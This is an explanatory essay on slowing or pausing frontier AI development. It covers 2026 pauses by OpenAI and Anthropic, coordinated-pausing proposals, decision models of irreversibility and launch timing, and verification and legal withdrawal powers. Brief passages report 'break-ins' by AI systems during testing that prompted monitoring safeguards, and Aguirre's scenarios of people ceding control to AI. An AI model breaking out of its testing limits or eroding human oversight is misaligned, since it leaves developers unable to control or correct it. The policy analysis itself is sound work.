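AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. By that standard, the August pause did very little. Even if pausing some training for two weeks delayed OpenAI's next model by the same amount, it would take 26 such pauses to gain the extra year Amodei wants, and every other leading laboratory would have to match them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

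The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less computing for the work itself, or two months' worth in a year. The loss applies only to monitored work and may shrink as the methods improve, but it lasts as long as the monitoring does. The safeguards also change both how and when OpenAI trains its models.

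The pauses also fail AI Impacts' test for a resisted temptation. Break-ins expose a company to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic had selfish reasons to stop them. Apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, the companies also mostly postponed what they wanted rather than gave it up. The most similar of the five historical cases is Asilomar, where scientists paused briefly, wrote safety rules and resumed their work. That worked well for recombinant DNA because the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. Nobody can count on that with AI, and OpenAI's rules failed within a month of the restart.

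*Coordinated Pausing* describes what a stronger arrangement would look like. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, other developers are told and pause related work, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper sets out four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
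- They all use one auditor, and pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

The events of 2026 come closest to the voluntary version. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so the warning spread. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when it was safe to resume. Outside evaluators could make those decisions easier to check, though Amodei's first step gives them no power to stop anything.

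Still, the pauses are evidence against the most extreme form of the lock-in claim, that competition prevents a company from stopping at all. Anthropic froze its practice tasks for a month in the spring, and its accounts show that its revenue kept growing. OpenAI held back its largest training run while it was preparing to release a major model. Neither case shows what would happen if a company stopped for a year.

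### Unnecessary, self-serving or inadequate

Trump objects that slowing down could hand the lead to China. Amodei partly agrees, so he wants to restrict China's access to chips. Alberto, though, thinks China is far enough behind for the leading American companies to slow down safely. The rivalry between the American and Chinese governments also makes Amodei's plan harder to carry out, because Beijing has little reason to join an agreement whose backers say they intend to keep China behind.

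Others suspect the companies' motives. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its share sale when Amodei published his first essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between calling for a slower pace and raising money to build more capable models. Some readers saw the essay as marketing, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Limits on new capabilities could also protect the leading companies, and strict evaluation would be a heavier burden for a small rival than for Anthropic.

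Self-interest is a reason to look at what each company has given up, though it doesn't make the warning false. Anthropic gives up little by admitting evaluators, and doing so need not slow its work. The limits on progress that would require it to give up a great deal depend on other companies and governments. The spring freeze and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of sincerity, because in both cases a company delayed its own work without waiting for its competitors.

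Mowshowitz thinks all this falls far short of what is needed. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it adopts good practices and market pressure makes others copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often take more interest in those practices afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work, but he objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which spurs its rivals to do the same, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate" for such a system. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can lead by example from second place. If so, Anthropic could let a competitor pull somewhat ahead without losing its influence on safety, which weakens one of its main reasons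 for refusing to slow down alone.

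## Deciding when a step cannot be taken back

A company considering a pause has to decide before it knows how dangerous its system is. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Manufacturers had sold CFCs for about forty years, for example, before chemists worked out that the gases would damage the ozone layer.

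Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts, and advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and favour options they could correct quickly and cheaply. That will be harder if AI speeds up research, because people will have less time to notice a mistake before more depends on it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

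### What a year of waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 showed why keeping a choice open has a value of its own: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry. Suppose a government can build a dam that would flood a valley. It can wait and still build next year, but once it builds, it can't bring the valley back. Comparing the average benefits of building now and waiting leaves out the benefit of using what the government learns while it waits. This extra benefit is called the option value, and it exists even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

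Now suppose a company can launch an AI system that nobody could later withdraw. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and brings a gain of 100, and a 20% chance that it causes a loss of 200. Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90. If tests during the year catch every dangerous system, the company launches only if its system is safe, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. If the tests catch none, the company launches anyway, and waiting is worth 72 − 40 = 32. If they catch a share d of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 32 + 40d. This is more than the 40 from launching now when d is above 0.2, or when the tests catch more than a fifth of dangerous systems.

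If the tests also wrongly condemn one safe system in ten, waiting loses another 7.2, so the tests must catch more of the dangerous systems, over 38%, to justify waiting. But if the company could undo a bad launch and lose only 20 instead of 200, launching now would be worth 76, and it should launch at once even if waiting a year would reveal every danger.

Nobody knows the real numbers for advanced AI, but the calculation is still useful. It shows that a year's pause in which nobody runs tests loses 8 and gains nothing, so anyone who wants a pause has to explain what people will learn during it and how that could change the decision.

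### If a rival may launch first

Suppose a rival may launch its own system during the year, and the first launch decides the outcome. The rival's system is just as risky, and a disaster hurts the company whoever causes it. The company's best choice then depends on how likely the rival is to launch and how much the company minds coming second. The table gives the highest chance of a rival's launch at which waiting is still the better choice.

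| Value to the company of a rival's safe launch | If the year reveals every danger | If it reveals half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as good as its own | Waiting always pays | Waiting always pays |
| 50 | 44% | 23% |
| 0 | 29% | 13% |

In the middle row, if the year reveals every danger and the rival has a 60% chance of launching, waiting is worth only 29, so the company should launch now. If an agreement cuts that chance to 20%, waiting is worth 58 and the company should wait. The agreement makes caution worthwhile without making either system safer, but only if each side can believe the other is keeping to it.

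The example also assumes that launching first stops the rival. If the rival would launch a dangerous system anyway, hurrying gains the company less.

### Adopting a technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may prove disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The sectors where the technology could do least harm should therefore adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

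In a 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman calculate how long sectors should wait to adopt a new technology that might be disastrous. They assume a 20% initial chance that it is, and that a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. If no disaster appears, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. They also assume that in a disaster, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology is assumed to improve by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the last sectors should adopt it after about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, they should wait almost 60.

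There can be good reason to adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when progress is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little. By the paper's formula, only the more dangerous sectors would wait longer for the faster technology. The safest sectors would adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18.

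These figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a harm that grows at 3.8% a year forever counts as 500 times its first year's damage, while one that grows at 2.6% counts as 71 times. They also assume that the old and new technologies start out equally good, so early delay loses little, which Anthropic's customers would dispute for AI today.

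Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few of them use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption can be better, especially where they can reverse it. The two positions are compatible if people first try AI in places where they could remove it again. A hospital could try an AI system on one ward while keeping its old procedures on the others, but the same argument wouldn't justify giving an AI system control of an army as a trial.

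In the model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on AI would slow every sector but leave that order unchanged, and setting the right tax for each sector would require the government to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors decide for themselves.

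### What delay costs

Caution can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. If superintelligence would cure diseases and stop ageing, delaying it could do far more harm.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it gives people more years on average than never launching it when

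(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in his basic model is about eight months, by which time the risk is still nearly 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 2.6 years and the risk falls to about 3%. When research reduces the risk very slowly, launching early is better because waiting gains so little.

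But the basic model greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With a yearly death rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The rate would rise as people now alive grew older, but even at 1% the best wait would be nearly nine years. This doesn't affect the 97% figure, which concerns giving up superintelligence forever.

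Bostrom's more detailed models support getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now with a 20% risk, and the best pause lasts about 1.3 years and roughly halves that risk.

He also considers the case where developers can test the system and use the results to decide when to launch. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years because good results allow an earlier launch. As in the company's decision above, testing helps only if someone will act on the results.

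The plan relies on developers stopping when profit and rivalry give them the most reason to continue. It also assumes that an AI system does little harm before release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. A society that wants to pause late probably needs to build the means of stopping well beforehand.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If people who might live later also count, extinction is a much greater loss and a long delay is easier to justify. Bostrom doesn't claim that his results support any particular policy, and in what appears to be his own reply to readers, he says he wouldn't endorse counting only present people, all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

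Even people who care about humanity as a whole might accept some risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, and that better safety methods may not always make humanity safer, because these people might launch AGI earlier.

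### Ways to keep a choice open

Policies that make mistakes easier to undo reduce the need to know in advance whether AI is dangerous. Six such policies work in different ways, and each can fail.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months, and companies still often start with selected customers. But they usually choose the stages themselves and can rush them when a rival is close. Small trials also miss rare faults. A trial of 100,000 uses will almost certainly reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, but has only about a 1% chance of revealing one that appears once in 10 million.

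A rule or system with an expiry date ends unless people act to keep it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for regular reviews, but its rules continue if nobody acts on those reviews. An expiry date can fail, though, because legislators can make temporary powers permanent. In 2001 the US Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An agency that can no longer work without its AI system will also renew it whatever the review finds.

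To avoid that, the agency has to keep enough people who can do the work. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 so that officers could manage if satellite navigation failed. In the earlier example of benefit claims, keeping 800 caseworkers instead of 200 shortened the agency's recovery from a failed AI system by two years. If each caseworker costs $80,000 a year, the extra 600 cost $48 million a year. If each year of bad decisions would do $1 billion of harm, keeping them is worth the money when the yearly chance of such a failure is above 2.4%. But in a year when nothing goes wrong, those 600 people look like waste. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to stop them, but stopping a system helps little if nobody can take over its work.

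Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so limits on publishing them preserve the developer's power to withdraw the model. A government could require developers to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for a year before publishing its weights. Publication is generally legal today, and the White House's 2025 action plan encourages it. A rule in one country wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing similar models, and thieves could copy private weights. Limits could make the technology easier to control, but they would also leave the best models with fewer companies, which could become harder to challenge.

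Verifying large training runs would let rivals slow down without trusting one another. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips keep occasional records of the models they are training. Developers would have to account for the records, and inspectors would examine chips at random. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 chips would catch it about 95% of the time. If it used only 0.1%, the chance would be 26%. No international agreement yet provides for such inspections. Limits on computing also weaken with time, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. After three years, a developer could stay under the same limit and train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the limit was set.

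Governments can also give themselves the legal power to withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict access to a general-purpose model in the EU market, or to withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power to withdraw a model yet.

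The fine may be small for a fast-growing company because the limit is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million, little more than one day of its 2026 revenue. In 2027 the limit will rise to about 11 days of its 2026 revenue. The Commission also can't remove a model from the rest of the world or from computers that already hold its weights. If European businesses depend on the model, they will ask the Commission not to act.

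### Giving up AGI for tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should avoid the irreversible step altogether by preventing anyone from building AGI. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that companies should instead develop "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack at least part of this combination and that people can control. A program that can only design drugs would qualify, as would a general assistant that needs constant supervision.

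In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that the race to AGI can end in only four ways: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy one another's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He expects any country close to winning to face sabotage or attack, since its rivals would fear for their survival. He also expects people to give up control without resisting. A chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice will end up just clicking "yes, go ahead", and a company that checks every decision will lose to one that doesn't.

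His plan has four parts:

- Governments measure and verify the computing that companies use to train and run AI.
- They set hard limits on it, which AI chips can help to enforce.
- Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are liable for any harm, even if they took care. Those who build more limited systems get legal protection.
- Rules become stricter as systems become more dangerous, first within countries and later between them.

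He accepts that humanity may one day choose to build AGI, but wants people to make that decision together once they understand how to do it safely. One argument for his plan is that it keeps the choice open, since a world with only tools could still build AGI later but probably couldn't go back to tools once it had uncontrolled AGI.

The boundary may be hard to maintain. Someone may be able to make a very intelligent general assistant autonomous by adding ordinary software that lets it act without supervision. Companies have strong reasons to do this, because customers pay for agents that finish whole tasks. The limits on computing would also have to tighten as training methods improved, so governments would have to keep taking away computing power that companies had already been allowed to use.

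Aguirre responds to concerns about delaying AGI by arguing that AI tools could provide many of the medical benefits people expect from it. Bostrom agrees that this would affect how long to delay. In one of his scenarios with an 80% initial risk, the best pause lengthens from 6.3 years to 18 if medicine has already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. So the two men disagree partly about whether stopping ageing requires AGI, and research with narrow tools could help settle that without an irreversible launch.

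### When the safeguard becomes permanent

A body able to stop AI development everywhere would need access to data centres in every major country and a way to punish violators. It could keep banning AI after the danger had passed, or use its powers for something else. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian government, and that a worldwide ban might never end because development could not continue anywhere else.

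A delay to AGI could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes a person who means to go swimming but balks at the cold water. Officials might put off AGI in the same way, always planning to allow it a little later. Even if they don't procrastinate, each generation may prefer to leave the risk to the next if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy.

We can add this danger to the earlier launch example. Suppose waiting might turn into a permanent ban, worth 0, and the year would otherwise reveal every danger. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance of a permanent ban is below 44%. If the body might instead become a tyranny as bad as the disaster, at −200, the limit falls to about 12%. A cautious person therefore has reason to worry about how a safeguard ends as well as whether it works.

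One reply is that a body that enforces a ban on AGI needn't have AGI itself. The main reasons to think a future regime could last forever are that AI could police its subjects and wouldn't age or change sides. A body without such AI would still depend on inspectors, soldiers and member governments, any of whom might stop cooperating. This reply holds only if the ban covers the body too. If its own researchers could build the systems it bans everyone else from building, it would be far more dangerous than an ordinary inspectorate.

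A pause can also end by itself. If the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause needs no new authority, though Bostrom points out that leads are now only a few months long. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

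Longer agreements could begin on temporary terms. The countries that founded Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States a majority of the votes. In 1973 they replaced these with terms that capped any member's share at 40%. But a fixed term doesn't guarantee that the agreement will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

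A right to withdraw from a treaty gives members more protection but makes the treaty a weaker safeguard. Countries can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under an AI treaty with the same notice period, inspectors would have to stay until that period ended. Otherwise, a country could secretly start training a model on the day it gave notice and finish three months before a rival that gave notice the same day but waited for the period to end before starting.
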